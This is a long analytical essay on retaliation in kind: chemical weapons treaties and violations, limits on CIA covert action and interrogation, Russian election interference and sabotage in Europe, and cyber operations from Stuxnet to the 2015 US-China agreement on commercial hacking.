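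Whether Iran ever used gas is still disputed. American officials said in 1988 that it had, and some blamed it for part of the killing at Halabja. UN teams found Iraqi soldiers with mustard burns but could not establish whose gas had injured them, and Iraq's own gas could have blown back on them. Nobody has published convincing proof that Iran used gas, and survivors' accounts and captured documents from Halabja indicate that Iraq was responsible for the attack there.

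If Iran held back, it may have been partly because it had little to use. Either way, Iraq carried on, and its attacks became more effective towards the end of the war. Iran had an unusually strong version of the reciprocity argument, because UN experts had confirmed that Iraq was using chemical weapons and no other country was willing to make it stop. Even so, Iran joined the ban on chemical weapons in 1997, once a treaty with inspections was available.

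### How the Chemical Weapons Convention works

In June 1990 Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush agreed to stop producing chemical weapons, to cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each and to let inspectors watch. The agreement never took effect because a worldwide treaty superseded it. The United States at first wanted to keep some weapons until all countries able to make them had joined the treaty, and to keep the right to retaliate in kind. Bush gave up both demands in May 1991.

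Supporters of the binary shells said that new American weapons had forced Moscow to negotiate. The timing only partly supports this claim. Before American production began, Gorbachev had stopped Soviet production, and Shevardnadze had accepted in principle, in August 1987, that inspectors could go anywhere at short notice. But Congress had already approved the money by then, so Soviet leaders knew that the shells were coming. Gorbachev was also making concessions on other weapons for economic and political reasons, so it is hard to tell how much the shells influenced him.

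The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997. Only a few countries remain outside it, including Egypt, Israel and North Korea. The convention bans making or keeping any toxic chemical for use as a weapon, even one with legal uses, such as the chlorine used to treat water.

Verification begins with each government's own declarations. Within 30 days of joining the treaty, a government must declare its chemical weapons, the plants that have made them since 1946 and its plans to destroy both. It must also report on its chemical industry every year. The treaty sorts the most relevant chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents, mustard gas and other substances with almost no peaceful use, and a country may keep no more than one tonne of them for research, medicine and protection. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that industry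 uses in modest amounts, and Schedule 3 covers those it uses in bulk, such as phosgene.

Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then compare the declarations with what they find. At arsenals, they count and seal the weapons and stay to watch them being destroyed. At industrial plants above certain sizes, they look for signs that the owners are making something they haven't declared.

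| Inspection | Warning given | Longest normal stay |
|---|---|---|
| Plant handling Schedule 2 chemicals | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Plant making Schedule 3 chemicals | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other large organic chemical plants | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Challenge inspection at any site | 12 hours before inspectors reach the country | 84 hours |

Routine inspections cannot find an undeclared factory, so the treaty also provides for challenge inspections. Any member can demand one at any place in another member's territory, and the accused government cannot refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council of 41 member countries can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. The host must bring the inspectors to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival in the country and let them inside within 108 hours of that arrival. The host may cover sensitive equipment or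 limit which rooms they enter, but it must then show in another way that it is not breaking the treaty.

No country has ever asked for a challenge inspection. A government that did so might reveal its intelligence sources, find nothing because the host had used the delay to clean up, or provoke a demand to inspect its own sites. Countries such as Britain and Ukraine have instead invited OPCW experts to collect or test samples from attacks on their own territory. A victim also has the stronger option of asking for emergency assistance under Article X of the treaty. RUSI's *Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine Tests Global Norms to Breaking Point* notes that the OPCW must immediately follow such a request with an investigation.

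By July 2023 inspectors had verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents that members had declared. Russia, which had the largest stock at about 40,000 tonnes, finished in 2017. The United States finished more than a decade late, on 7 July 2023, when workers in Kentucky destroyed its last sarin rocket. It was late partly because people living near the depots objected to burning the weapons. Unlike with the Soviet germ programme, inspectors saw most of a huge Russian arsenal destroyed. Much of that arsenal was old, however, and other countries paid part of the cost of destroying it.

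### Syria and the Novichok poisonings

In August 2013 rockets filled with sarin killed hundreds of people, possibly more than 1,400, in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States blamed President Bashar al-Assad's forces and threatened air strikes. Syria then joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which left the country by June 2014.

Syria did not declare everything. In April 2017 a Syrian aircraft dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun, and government helicopters repeatedly dropped chlorine, which inspectors could not have told Syria to give up because it has many ordinary uses. Russia blocked the renewal of a joint UN and OPCW investigation that had blamed Assad. In 2018 the OPCW's members voted to let its staff identify the attackers in Syria, and the staff attributed several attacks to the Syrian air force, including one at Douma that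 killed 43 people. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. After Assad fell in December 2024, the new government invited inspectors back, and the inspectors now suspect that more than 100 sites had links to his programme.

In March 2018 two Russian officers tried to kill Sergei Skripal, a former double agent, with a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. He survived. Dawn Sturgess, who had no connection with him, died that July after her partner found the perfume bottle the officers had used to carry the poison. German laboratories found a similar nerve agent in the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny after he fell ill in August 2020. The OPCW confirmed both identifications. Russia, which had never declared a Novichok programme, denied responsibility.

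Navalny died in a Russian prison in 2024. In a statement to the OPCW, Ukraine (2026) cited the conclusion of five European governments that he had been poisoned there with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog.

A few grams of a Novichok agent are enough for an assassination, and no routine inspection could reliably find them. In 2019 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention added the Novichok agents to Schedule 1, so countries must now declare them. This closes a gap in the rules, but a government that wants a secret assassination weapon will not report it.

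### Chemical agents in Ukraine

The Convention lets police use tear gas but forbids soldiers to use it as a method of warfare. One reason is that troops cannot tell at once which gas is coming at them, so retaliation could escalate as it did in 1915. Another is that tear gas can help kill people. According to Ukraine's statement, Russian drones drop gas grenades to drive soldiers out of their shelters and into the open, where other weapons can reach them.

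On 20 September 2024 a grenade fell into a Ukrainian trench near Illinka. At Ukraine's request, the OPCW (2024) sent a team, which took charge of a grenade shell and two soil samples. Its laboratories found the tear gas CS. The Moscow Times (2024) reported that the experts did not try to establish who had used it. For a second report, the OPCW (2025) had two laboratories test samples separately, and both found CS or its traces in all the grenades that Ukraine had collected from dugouts. Laboratories again found CS in further samples covered by the OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (2025), published in June.

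Ukraine has since investigated the Illinka attack itself, with help from the OPCW, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026). The 79-page report, published in November 2026, blames Russian troops. *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that the OPCW found that Kyiv's handling of the evidence met its standards, while Russia's envoy said the case rested on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel. The laboratory findings leave little doubt that someone used CS at the front. The attribution to Russia is also convincing, because the grenades repeatedly landed on Ukrainian positions, but it comes from Ukraine rather than an independent investigator.

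Ukraine counts more than 14,000 Russian attacks with chemical munitions since the invasion began, according to the news agency UNN (2026). Nobody outside the country has checked that total. In 2024, the United States accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War that farmers now use to fumigate soil. The Dutch and German intelligence services made the same accusation in 2025.

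Diplomatic pressure has not grown with the evidence. Ukraine says that 59 countries backed a joint statement at the OPCW's annual conference in 2024. In November 2026, 34 countries and the European Union (Dunya News, *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*, 2026) demanded that Russia immediately end the use of "any toxic chemicals" (Fenbert, *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents as weapons*, 2026). The two statements may have differed in ways that affected who signed.

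### Replies other than gas

No government is known to have started making chemical or biological weapons again because of these violations. The United States continued destroying its chemical weapons after the attacks in Syria and Salisbury, and finished while Russian troops were fighting in Ukraine. The United States and its allies had other ways to respond. American missiles hit a Syrian air base in 2017, and American, British and French forces attacked Syrian chemical weapons sites the next year. After Salisbury, Britain and its allies expelled about 150 Russian diplomats and suspected spies.

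These responses punished the violations without copying them, but did not reliably prevent more. Assad's forces used chlorine after the first missile strike, and expelling Russian diplomats over the Skripal poisoning did not prevent Navalny's. But for countries with strong conventional forces or nuclear weapons, new stocks of gas would have added little to these options. Ukraine is in a weaker position, and its soldiers suffer the consequences directly.

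The main allegation that a victim has replied in kind comes from Moscow. According to Arms Control Today's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*, Russia accused Ukraine in early 2025 of using toxic chemicals as weapons, and Ukraine called this disinformation. Aleshin (2026), on the Russian state news site Vesti, relays the more specific charge that Ukrainian forces used munitions containing chloropicrin in the Donetsk region on 6 January and 17 April 2026. A Russian accusation in state media is not proof, but if Russia has shells, soil or injured soldiers to show, OPCW experts could examine them as they did the grenades from Illinka.

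## Limits on covert action after 1975, and pressure to drop them

In November 1975 a Senate committee chaired by Frank Church published an account of CIA plots to kill foreign leaders. President Gerald Ford had pressed the senators to keep it secret. He warned that hostile countries would exploit the material to do "maximum damage" to America's reputation, according to the newspaper report *Senate Panel, Reporting on C.I.A., Asserts U.S. Aides Were Involved in Plots*. The Senate declined to stop publication.

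The Church Committee's *Alleged Assassination Plots Involving Foreign Leaders* (1975) described at least eight CIA plots against Cuba's Fidel Castro, some of them involving the Mafia. The CIA had also sent poison to Congo to kill Patrice Lumumba, but his Congolese enemies killed him before anyone used it. The committee found that no foreign leader had died from a plot that American officials started.

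The Doolittle panel had wanted the United States to be more ruthless than its enemies. The Church Committee concluded the opposite: "The United States must not adopt the tactics of the enemy." The senators accepted that Americans had believed they faced a "monolithic enemy", and that this helped to explain the assassination plots without justifying them. They objected that bad methods weaken the country that uses them, an argument that did not depend on the Soviet Union being innocent. That kind of harm is hard to measure, but none of the plots had succeeded, so there was little benefit to weigh against it.

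### Approval, reporting and the assassination ban

Congress had already passed the Hughes–Ryan Amendment in December 1974, which barred the CIA from spending money on covert action unless the president found the operation important to national security and reported it to Congress. The amendment was aimed at plausible deniability. The Church Committee could not establish whether any president ordered the attempts on Castro's life, partly because officials had avoided speaking plainly about assassination. The Senate and the House then set up permanent intelligence committees. In 1991, after officials under President Ronald Reagan had secretly sold arms to Iran and used the profits to supply rebels in Nicaragua, Congress required the president's approval to be in writing and ruled out approval after the fact.

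Ford banned "political assassination" by government employees in an executive order of February 1976. Jimmy Carter and Reagan issued similar bans, leaving out the word "political". The Church Committee had asked for a law, but Congress never passed one, so a president can still change the rule alone. None of the orders defines assassination, and government lawyers have since argued that killing an enemy in war or in self-defence does not count. On that basis, the United States has killed many people with drones since 2001.

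The United States adopted these limits unilaterally, and Soviet services did not copy them. In 1978 an assassin in London killed Georgi Markov, a Bulgarian dissident, with a pellet of ricin. Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB general, later said that the KGB had supplied the poison to the Bulgarian secret service. In December 1979 a KGB agent poisoned the Afghan president, Hafizullah Amin, and Soviet commandos shot him the same day. In the 1980s the KGB spread a story that the Pentagon had created AIDS.

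So the prediction that the rival would carry on was right, but this was a weak test of American restraint because the United States had given up very little apart from assassination. The new rules mostly governed who had to approve an operation and who had to know about it. Carter approved secret aid to Afghan rebels in July 1979, and under Reagan the programme grew to hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

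Critics of the limits have two serious examples of harm from them. One is Angola, where the Senate voted in December 1975 to cut off secret aid to the factions fighting a Soviet-backed movement. That movement won, and Henry Kissinger blamed Congress. But Cuban troops had begun arriving in large numbers the month before, while the CIA was still funding the factions, and more money would hardly have made them a match for an army.

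The other example is Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda. The 9/11 Commission found that White House officials thought they had authorised the CIA to have him killed, while CIA officers believed their Afghan allies were allowed to kill him only while genuinely trying to capture him. The assassination ban probably contributed to that confusion. But the ban did not stop President Bill Clinton from firing cruise missiles in August 1998 at a camp where he expected bin Laden to be, and the commission found that later plans failed largely because intelligence about his location was doubtful. Neither example shows that the United States lost anything by not matching Soviet assassinations.

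### Interrogation after 2001

In February 2002 President George W. Bush decided that the Geneva Conventions did not protect members of al-Qaeda, which had signed no treaty and ignored the laws of war. This reasoning was the "may" form of the reciprocity argument. His secretary of state, Colin Powell, had warned him that the decision would "undermine the protections of the law of war for our troops". Powell was thinking of future enemies, who could make the same argument about American prisoners.

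The methods that American interrogators then used came from the country's enemies in the Korean War. In the 1950s Albert Biderman, a sociologist working for the air force, interviewed airmen who had made false confessions as prisoners in that war. His findings agreed with those of Hinkle and Wolff, and in 1957 he published a chart of the methods their captors had used.

The American armed forces used such knowledge to prepare their own people for capture. At SERE (survival, evasion, resistance and escape) schools, instructors hooded and slapped trainees, deprived them of sleep and made them hold painful positions. The navy's school also used waterboarding, pouring water over a cloth on the trainee's face to create a feeling of drowning. The trainees were volunteers under medical supervision and could stop.

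From there the methods reached interrogators by two routes. The CIA hired James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen, psychologists who had worked in the air force's SERE programme but had never been interrogators. They proposed using SERE methods on Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner captured in Pakistan in March 2002. The Justice Department approved ten methods on 1 August, partly because SERE trainees had rarely suffered lasting harm. That month the CIA waterboarded Abu Zubaydah at least 83 times.

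The military sent interrogators from its prison at Guantánamo Bay to learn from SERE instructors. In December 2002 SERE trainers used Biderman's chart to teach a class at the prison, removing only its title, which referred to communist coercion. That month the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, approved stripping prisoners, putting them in stress positions and frightening them with dogs. He withdrew his general approval six weeks later, but by then the methods had begun to spread to Afghanistan, and they later reached Iraq.

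The Senate Armed Services Committee traced this history in 2008. It held senior officials responsible for the abuse at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, rejecting the explanation that a few soldiers acting alone were to blame. Its documents included a July 2002 warning to the Pentagon from the agency that oversaw SERE training. The agency said that torture produces unreliable information, and that adversaries could cite American torture to justify torturing captured Americans.

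In December 2014 the Senate Intelligence Committee published a summary of its inquiry, based on more than six million pages of CIA records. The CIA had held at least 119 people, at least 26 of them wrongly, and had used what it called "enhanced interrogation techniques" on 39. One prisoner, Gul Rahman, probably died of cold while chained half-naked to a concrete floor. The committee examined the CIA's 20 main examples of the techniques' success and found each one wrong in some basic respect. Often the information had come from another source, or the prisoner had given it before the harsh treatment began.

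In its reply, the CIA admitted serious mistakes in running the programme but insisted these prisoners had provided information that helped to stop attacks and save lives. Republican members of the committee also objected that its staff had not interviewed the CIA officers involved. This was a weakness, because cables do not record everything an interrogator knows. But the CIA did not claim that only harsh methods could have produced the information, and its director, John Brennan, called the link between the methods and the useful information "unknowable". Anyone who says a country must use such methods needs to show that it would lose something by abstaining, and the agency with the best access to the evidence said it could not show this.

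The harm from dropping limits was better documented. The CIA sent the prisoner Ibn al-Shaykh al-Libi to Egypt, where he said that Iraq had trained al-Qaeda members to use chemical and biological weapons. Powell repeated the claim to the United Nations in February 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq. Libi later withdrew it and said he had made it up to stop the abuse.

President Barack Obama ended the CIA programme by executive order in January 2009. To make that harder to reverse, Senators John McCain and Dianne Feinstein proposed a law limiting all American agencies to the interrogation methods in the army's publicly available field manual. McCain, whom the North Vietnamese had tortured as a prisoner, argued that the question "isn't about our enemies; it's about us". The Senate approved the proposal 78 to 21, and Obama signed it in November 2015.

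In January 2017 President Donald Trump made the reciprocity argument for torture, telling ABC News that Islamic State was beheading people and that "we have to fight fire with fire". He thought torture worked but said he would defer to his defence secretary, James Mattis, who disagreed. Congress left the law in place.

### Election interference in 2016

In 2016 Russian military intelligence stole emails from the Democratic Party and from the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, and had them published. Russians working for a company in St Petersburg also posed as American voters on social media. According to Michael Isikoff and David Corn's *Russian Roulette* (2018), White House staff drew up plans to reply in kind, including attacks on Russian news sites and leaks of embarrassing information about Vladimir Putin. Susan Rice, the national security adviser, told them to stop.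 Obama instead warned Putin privately in September, and the US government publicly blamed Russia on 7 October. After the election, Obama expelled 35 Russian officials and imposed sanctions.

Obama's advisers had good reasons for caution. Russian hackers had been probing state voter registration systems, and an attack on those systems on election day would have been far worse than the leaks. Trump was already saying the election was rigged, so a dramatic response might have looked like an attempt to help Clinton. No evidence has emerged that Russia changed any votes.

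The case against the decision is based on what Russia did next. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2020 that the Russian campaign had continued after the warnings, with more leaks and social media posts up to election day. It also found that the government had been poorly prepared and had few options ready. The warnings did not end the interference. They may have prevented an attack on the voting itself, or Russia may never have planned one. In 2018 the United States began to answer Russian interference with cyber operations.

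Moscow had its own version of the argument. American intelligence agencies reported in January 2017 that Putin had described the Panama Papers, a leak of financial records that embarrassed some of his associates, as an American operation to defame Russia. Journalists had published the records, and no public evidence supports his claim. But he may have believed it, and so thought he was retaliating.

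### Whether Europe should answer sabotage in kind

European governments now face a similar choice about sabotage. Two research centres counted more than 110 acts of sabotage and attempted attacks in Europe by people with links to Moscow between January and July 2025 (cited in ICCT's *In the Media*, 2025). Officials call these "hybrid" attacks, meaning hostile acts short of open war. In November 2025, an explosion damaged a Polish railway that carries aid to Ukraine.

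*Europe thinks the unthinkable* (Jack and Kayali, 2025) reported that officials were considering joint offensive cyber operations, faster public accusations and surprise military exercises. One EU diplomat said any new measures "need to have plausible deniability", much as the American government had said in 1948. A NATO diplomat was open to "asymmetric responses" but said "we aren't going to stoop to the same tactics as Russia".

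Admiral Giuseppe Cavo Dragone, who chairs NATO's Military Committee, told the Financial Times that the alliance was thinking about being "proactive instead of reactive". He added that a "pre-emptive strike" could in some circumstances count as defensive, according to The Kyiv Independent's *NATO may get more aggressive in countering Russia's hybrid attacks*. He also acknowledged, Fox News reported, that ethics and law limit NATO more than Russia and put the alliance in "a harder position". Putin had asked of Europe's rearmament, "Is it just rhetoric, or is it time for us to respond?"

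Those who want to hit back have the stronger evidence about what Russia will do. Europe has mostly responded with better defences and public blame, and the attacks have continued. Lithuania's foreign minister, Kęstutis Budrys, argued in December 2026 that Moscow would take inaction to mean it can do whatever it likes, according to PRO TV Chișinău's *NATO, divizată în privința unui răspuns mai ferm la provocările Rusiei* (2026). Greene, Kagan and colleagues warn in *War Without End* (2026) that without action now, Russia will keep setting the terms of escalation. Linas Kojala, who heads a Lithuanian research centre, wants governments to have the money and legal powers ready so that each attack brings a specific response, according to InternetUA's summary of a New York Times report.

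None of this shows that European sabotage would work. Russia is attacking the countries that support Ukraine in order to weaken that support, and it would have that reason whether or not Europeans sabotaged Russian railways. Retaliation might give Russia more to lose, but it could also lead to war with a nuclear power. Governments have not been able to prove Russian responsibility in every case, and retaliating for something Russia did not do would be an unprovoked attack. They can also respond without copying Russia's methods. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, urged countries to send Ukraine more help if they "really want to send a signal to the Russians", according to The Brussels Times' *NATO says it is ready to counter Russian hybrid attacks* (2026). Such aid would probably hurt Russia more than a burnt warehouse would, and it directly defeats the purpose of the sabotage.

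Germany has moved furthest towards replying in kind. On 13 November 2026 its parliament voted by 308 to 190, with 71 abstentions, to let the intelligence agencies hack foreign systems, sabotage adversaries' supply chains and disable hostile hackers' servers. The vote was a sharp break for a country that remembers the Nazi and communist secret police, the Gestapo and the Stasi. The government cited a changing threat, but the interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, also said that the agencies would now be "on equal footing with our European partners" (Martin, 2026, *German parliament passes law giving spy agencies hacking, sabotage powers*). He was appealing to what allies do rather than what adversaries do, and that comparison does not show whether sabotage would change Russian behaviour.

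NATO's foreign ministers could not agree on a firmer response when they met on 2 December 2026, and they issued no joint statement. According to a Politico report relayed by PRO TV Chișinău, eastern members pressed for action, others feared a wider war, and the United States wanted to keep Russia in peace talks. Poland's proposal to shoot down Russian missiles over Ukraine before they reached NATO airspace also failed to win agreement, though it would have been forward defence rather than retaliation in kind. Individual countries can still act alone, and the Atlantic Council's *NATO shouldn’t wait for consensus to counter Russian attacks* (2026) notes that some are already moving their defences forward. Rutte said after the meeting that not everything NATO does would be visible, so some retaliation may already be under way that Moscow probably knows more about than European voters do.

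## Cyber operations up to the 2015 agreement between the United States and China

The powers that Germany's parliament approved in November 2026 cover hacking both to learn secrets and to break things. Both are cyber operations, which means breaking into, spying on or disrupting another party's computer systems, but governments usually judge these operations by their purpose. Spying collects information that helps a government make policy or prepare for war. Commercial theft takes designs, prices or negotiating plans for the thief's own companies to use. Disruption stops computers from working or damages the machines they control.

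The reciprocity argument works differently for espionage, commercial theft and disruption. Every large country spies, and officials rarely deny it. In 2015, after hackers took the personnel records of millions of American government employees, the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, said that one had to "salute the Chinese" and that the United States would have done the same. The United States regarded commercial theft as cheating but had little interest in retaliating in kind, because the government would have had to choose which American company received the stolen secrets. Disruption is the closest of the three to armed attack, so retaliating in kind carries the greatest risk of escalation.

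A victim can't always tell these purposes apart, because an intruder who can copy files can often delete them too. This problem became more serious with later Chinese intrusions into American infrastructure.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was the first publicly known cyberattack to wreck industrial machinery. It targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where centrifuges spin uranium gas fast enough to separate lighter atoms from heavier ones. The plant's control computers had no internet connection, so the attackers relied on infected USB sticks and contractors' equipment to carry the program inside. The program did damage only if it found a particular arrangement of Siemens controllers and motor drives.

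The security company Symantec found from the code that Stuxnet waited some weeks, then raised the motors' frequency from about 1,064 cycles a second to 1,410, close to the point at which the rotors break, for 15 minutes. About four weeks later it slowed the motors almost to a standstill for 50 minutes, then repeated the sequence. The operators' screens showed normal readings throughout. An earlier version had closed valves to raise the gas pressure.

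International inspectors saw that Iran had taken about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges out of service around the end of 2009, probably because of Stuxnet. American officials later told reporters that the sabotage had delayed the nuclear programme by eighteen months to two years. This estimate looks too high, because Iran soon replaced the machines and was producing more enriched uranium at the end of 2010 than a year earlier. Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, argued in 2013 that the attack may have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses that its engineers could fix. But Iran might have expanded faster without the attack. The planners also wanted to persuade Israel not to bomb Natanz, and Israel did not do so in those years, though Stuxnet may have had little to do with that.

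With Stuxnet, the United States and Israel used a new kind of weapon first, so they could not have justified it by saying that Iran already did such things. Iran was enriching uranium in defiance of the UN Security Council, but it was not sabotaging other countries' factories with software. President Barack Obama worried that others would follow and cite the American example. According to a New York Times account quoted in The Intercept's *NSA Claims Iran Learned from Western Cyberattacks* (2015), he feared that admitting the weapon's use "could enable other countries, terrorists or hackers to justify their own attacks".

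### Iran's response

In April 2012 an attack destroyed data in Iran's oil industry. That August, hackers wiped more than 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the state oil company of Iran's regional rival, according to The Hill's *Snowden file*. Iranian hackers also began a long series of attacks on American banks, flooding their websites with so many requests that customers could not reach them.

Staff at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, wrote in a secret briefing of April 2013 that the bank attacks were "in retaliation to Western activities against Iran's nuclear sector" and that senior Iranian officials knew about them. They saw the Aramco attack as evidence that Iran could learn from others, since Iran had just suffered a similar attack. The Intercept obtained the briefing from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor.

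This is good evidence, because the NSA staff were writing for their own director and had no obvious reason to blame their own side. But they did not name Stuxnet, and Iran had other grievances. Sanctions had cut many Iranian banks off from the main international payment network in March 2012, which would also explain the choice of banks as targets. Flooding a website is simple, and Iran did not need Stuxnet to learn how to do it. The evidence of copying is better for the attack on Aramco, but the model was probably the attack on Iran's oil industry, and nobody has proved who carried that out.

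In October 2012 the American defence secretary, Leon Panetta, warned of a "cyber-Pearl Harbor", citing the attacks on Aramco and the banks. He said the armed forces had developed the means to act against an imminent cyberattack. He did not mention Stuxnet. His audience heard that America needed cyberweapons because of its adversaries' actions, although one of those adversaries was at least partly responding to American cyberweapons.

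Iran would probably have built a hacking force anyway, since the government had already used hackers against its opponents at home. But the earlier attacks on Iran gave it a reason to use that force abroad and an example to follow. The prediction that Iran would attack foreign computer systems came true partly because of American operations.

The exchange stayed limited. The bank attacks ended around the middle of 2013, when Iranians elected a president who wanted a nuclear deal. In early 2014 hackers wiped computers at the Las Vegas Sands casino company, whose owner, Sheldon Adelson, had suggested exploding a nuclear bomb in the Iranian desert as a warning. Clapper later blamed Iran for the attack. Neither the end of the bank attacks nor the attack on Sands followed an American cyber operation, so Iran was probably reacting to its relations with the United States as a whole.

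### Pressure on China

Chinese hackers had been stealing from American companies for years. In February 2013 the security company Mandiant traced much of the theft to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. An American commission put the annual cost of all intellectual property theft at more than $300 billion and attributed 50 to 80 per cent of it to China. That estimate was very rough and included theft that involved no hacking.

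Obama raised the subject with President Xi Jinping in California that June, in the same week that newspapers began to publish Snowden's documents. China could now reply that the United States did it too. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) quotes a 2014 editorial in the Global Times, a state-run Chinese newspaper, on America's "hypocrisy and arrogance". The charge was fair as far as spying went, because the documents showed that the NSA had broken into foreign companies, including the Chinese telecoms firm Huawei. But the Chinese argument depended on treating such spying as equivalent to stealing trade secrets for a country's own companies, and nobody has published evidence that the NSA gave foreign companies' trade secrets to their American competitors.

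On 19 May 2014 American prosecutors charged five officers of China's Unit 61398 with hacking, the first such charges against members of a foreign government. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations*, the hackers had targeted five companies and a trade union between 2006 and 2014. One officer allegedly stole pipe designs from Westinghouse while it was building four nuclear power plants in China. Another allegedly took files on costs and legal strategy from the solar panel maker SolarWorld during a trade dispute with Chinese manufacturers. China summoned the American ambassador and suspended cooperation on cyber issues, as Tandon (2014) reported in *US files first charges on hacking, infuriating China*.

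The officers were unlikely ever to face an American court, but sanctions could hurt Chinese companies directly. In April 2015 Obama gave himself the power to freeze the property of anyone who profited from such theft. By the end of August officials were discussing "unprecedented economic sanctions", according to a Washington Post report relayed by Fortune (2015). Xi was due in Washington in September for his first state visit as president. According to Segal and Laskai's *A New Old Threat*, Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's most senior officials, to negotiate before sanctions could spoil the visit. After all-night talks, the Americans put the sanctions on hold.

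### The promise of September 2015

On 25 September Obama and Xi announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property". The commitment covered trade secrets and other confidential business information, but applied only to theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The White House published the text in *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the same wording in its own list of the visit's results.

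Spying for national security therefore remained allowed, and the boundary was vague because a stolen design for navigation equipment could help both an air force and a manufacturer. The word "knowingly" was another weak point. At their joint news conference, Obama said Xi had told him he could not guarantee the behaviour of all 1.3 billion people in China (White House, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China*, 2015). That was reasonable, but it also gave a government that used private hackers an easy excuse.

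Both countries made the promise, but it required more of China. Obama said the United States already did not steal for commercial gain, so by his account it gave up nothing. China had to change its conduct under threat of sanctions. Obama kept those sanctions available and said the question was now "are words followed by actions?"

The two governments agreed to meet twice a year, answer each other's requests for help with investigations, and set up a hotline. China made a similar promise to Britain in October, and the G20 countries adopted nearly identical language in November. Burke (2021), in *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm*, thinks the G20 would probably not have done so without the US-China agreement.

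### What FireEye counted

The best-known evidence on whether China kept the promise comes from FireEye. Its analysts studied 72 groups that they suspected of working in China or for Chinese interests, from early 2013 to the middle of 2016. They counted 262 successful break-ins, 182 at organisations in the United States and 80 at organisations in 25 other places. The total covers break-ins of every kind, not just those that stole trade secrets.

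The company also plotted the number of break-ins active each month, which fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. A break-in that lasted several months counts in each of those months, so the total drops when victims remove old intruders as well as when fewer new ones get in.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2013 | Mandiant exposes Unit 61398; about 60 active break-ins |
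| May 2014 | The United States charges five officers |
| Mid-2014 | The fall begins |
| September 2015 | Obama and Xi announce their promise |
| Autumn 2015 | Active break-ins drop below ten a month |
| December 2015 | China reorganises its military hackers |

The fall therefore began more than a year before the agreement, and it was incomplete. Between September 2015 and June 2016, FireEye saw 13 of the groups break into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. In several cases its analysts saw no data being taken, and in others they could not tell whether the purpose was commercial or military.

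FireEye could see only the hacking that it found on its customers' systems or in its own investigations. But it sells protection against hackers, so it had no commercial interest in reporting a decline in hacking. International Business Times' *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs* reported that the company had cut its 2016 revenue forecast from at least $780 million to at most $728 million, partly because its investigations were becoming smaller and shorter.

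### Why the break-ins fell

The decline began just after the American charges of May 2014, so American pressure fits the timing well if it includes those charges. The 2015 agreement came too late to have started the decline and at most kept the numbers low. FireEye suspected that a further drop before Xi's visit might have been arranged to avoid bad publicity.

Xi also had domestic reasons to control his hackers. According to The Strategist's *Hacking for ca$h* (2018), many army hackers were stealing for private gain after work, using the systems they had built during office hours, and his campaign against corruption caught them. This could explain a fall in 2014. The army's reorganisation is a weaker explanation for the start of the fall, because the new force that brought its hackers together did not exist until the end of December 2015, though plans for it may have had some effect earlier.

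The third possibility is that China became better at hiding. The Hill's *China's anti-hacking pledge put to the test* cited security analysts who believed Beijing had responded to the 2014 charges by moving commercial theft from the army to the Ministry of State Security, the civilian spy agency, whose hackers were more skilled and harder to trace. But Segal's *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* cites a finding by the Russian security company Kaspersky that Chinese hacking of Russian defence, nuclear and aviation targets nearly tripled in early 2016. That suggests some hackers had changed targets rather than only becoming better hidden.

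All three explanations are probably partly right. American officials had exposed army hackers whom Xi already wanted to control, and he could tighten discipline, save his visit and give the work to better spies at the same time. If so, American pressure did more to change China's methods of theft than to stop it.

### Renewed theft

In November 2017 American prosecutors charged three men connected with Boyusec, a Chinese security company, with hacking Moody's Analytics, Siemens and Trimble, a maker of satellite navigation equipment. The alleged theft from Trimble happened within months of the 2015 promise. Prosecutors did not accuse the Chinese government of ordering it, although outside researchers had linked Boyusec to the Ministry of State Security.

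Experts still disagreed in mid-2018 about whether China was complying with the agreement. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research centre, said "Most people think it's holding" (Mitchell, 2018, *CSIS' Lewis*). The Strategist's *Careful what you wish for* found little evidence of break-ins that clearly violated the agreement, partly because its terms were so loose. The Trump administration, which was preparing tariffs on Chinese goods, had already declared in March that China "conducts and supports" theft from American companies' networks (Federal Register, 2018).

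The evidence against China grew stronger that autumn. In November Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement and that its behaviour had worsened over the past year, Bloomberg reported. The South China Morning Post's *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US?* reported that he also said attacks had dropped dramatically since 2015. In December prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers with working in association with the Ministry of State Security to steal from at least 45 technology companies. The American and British governments said the hacking broke China's promises.

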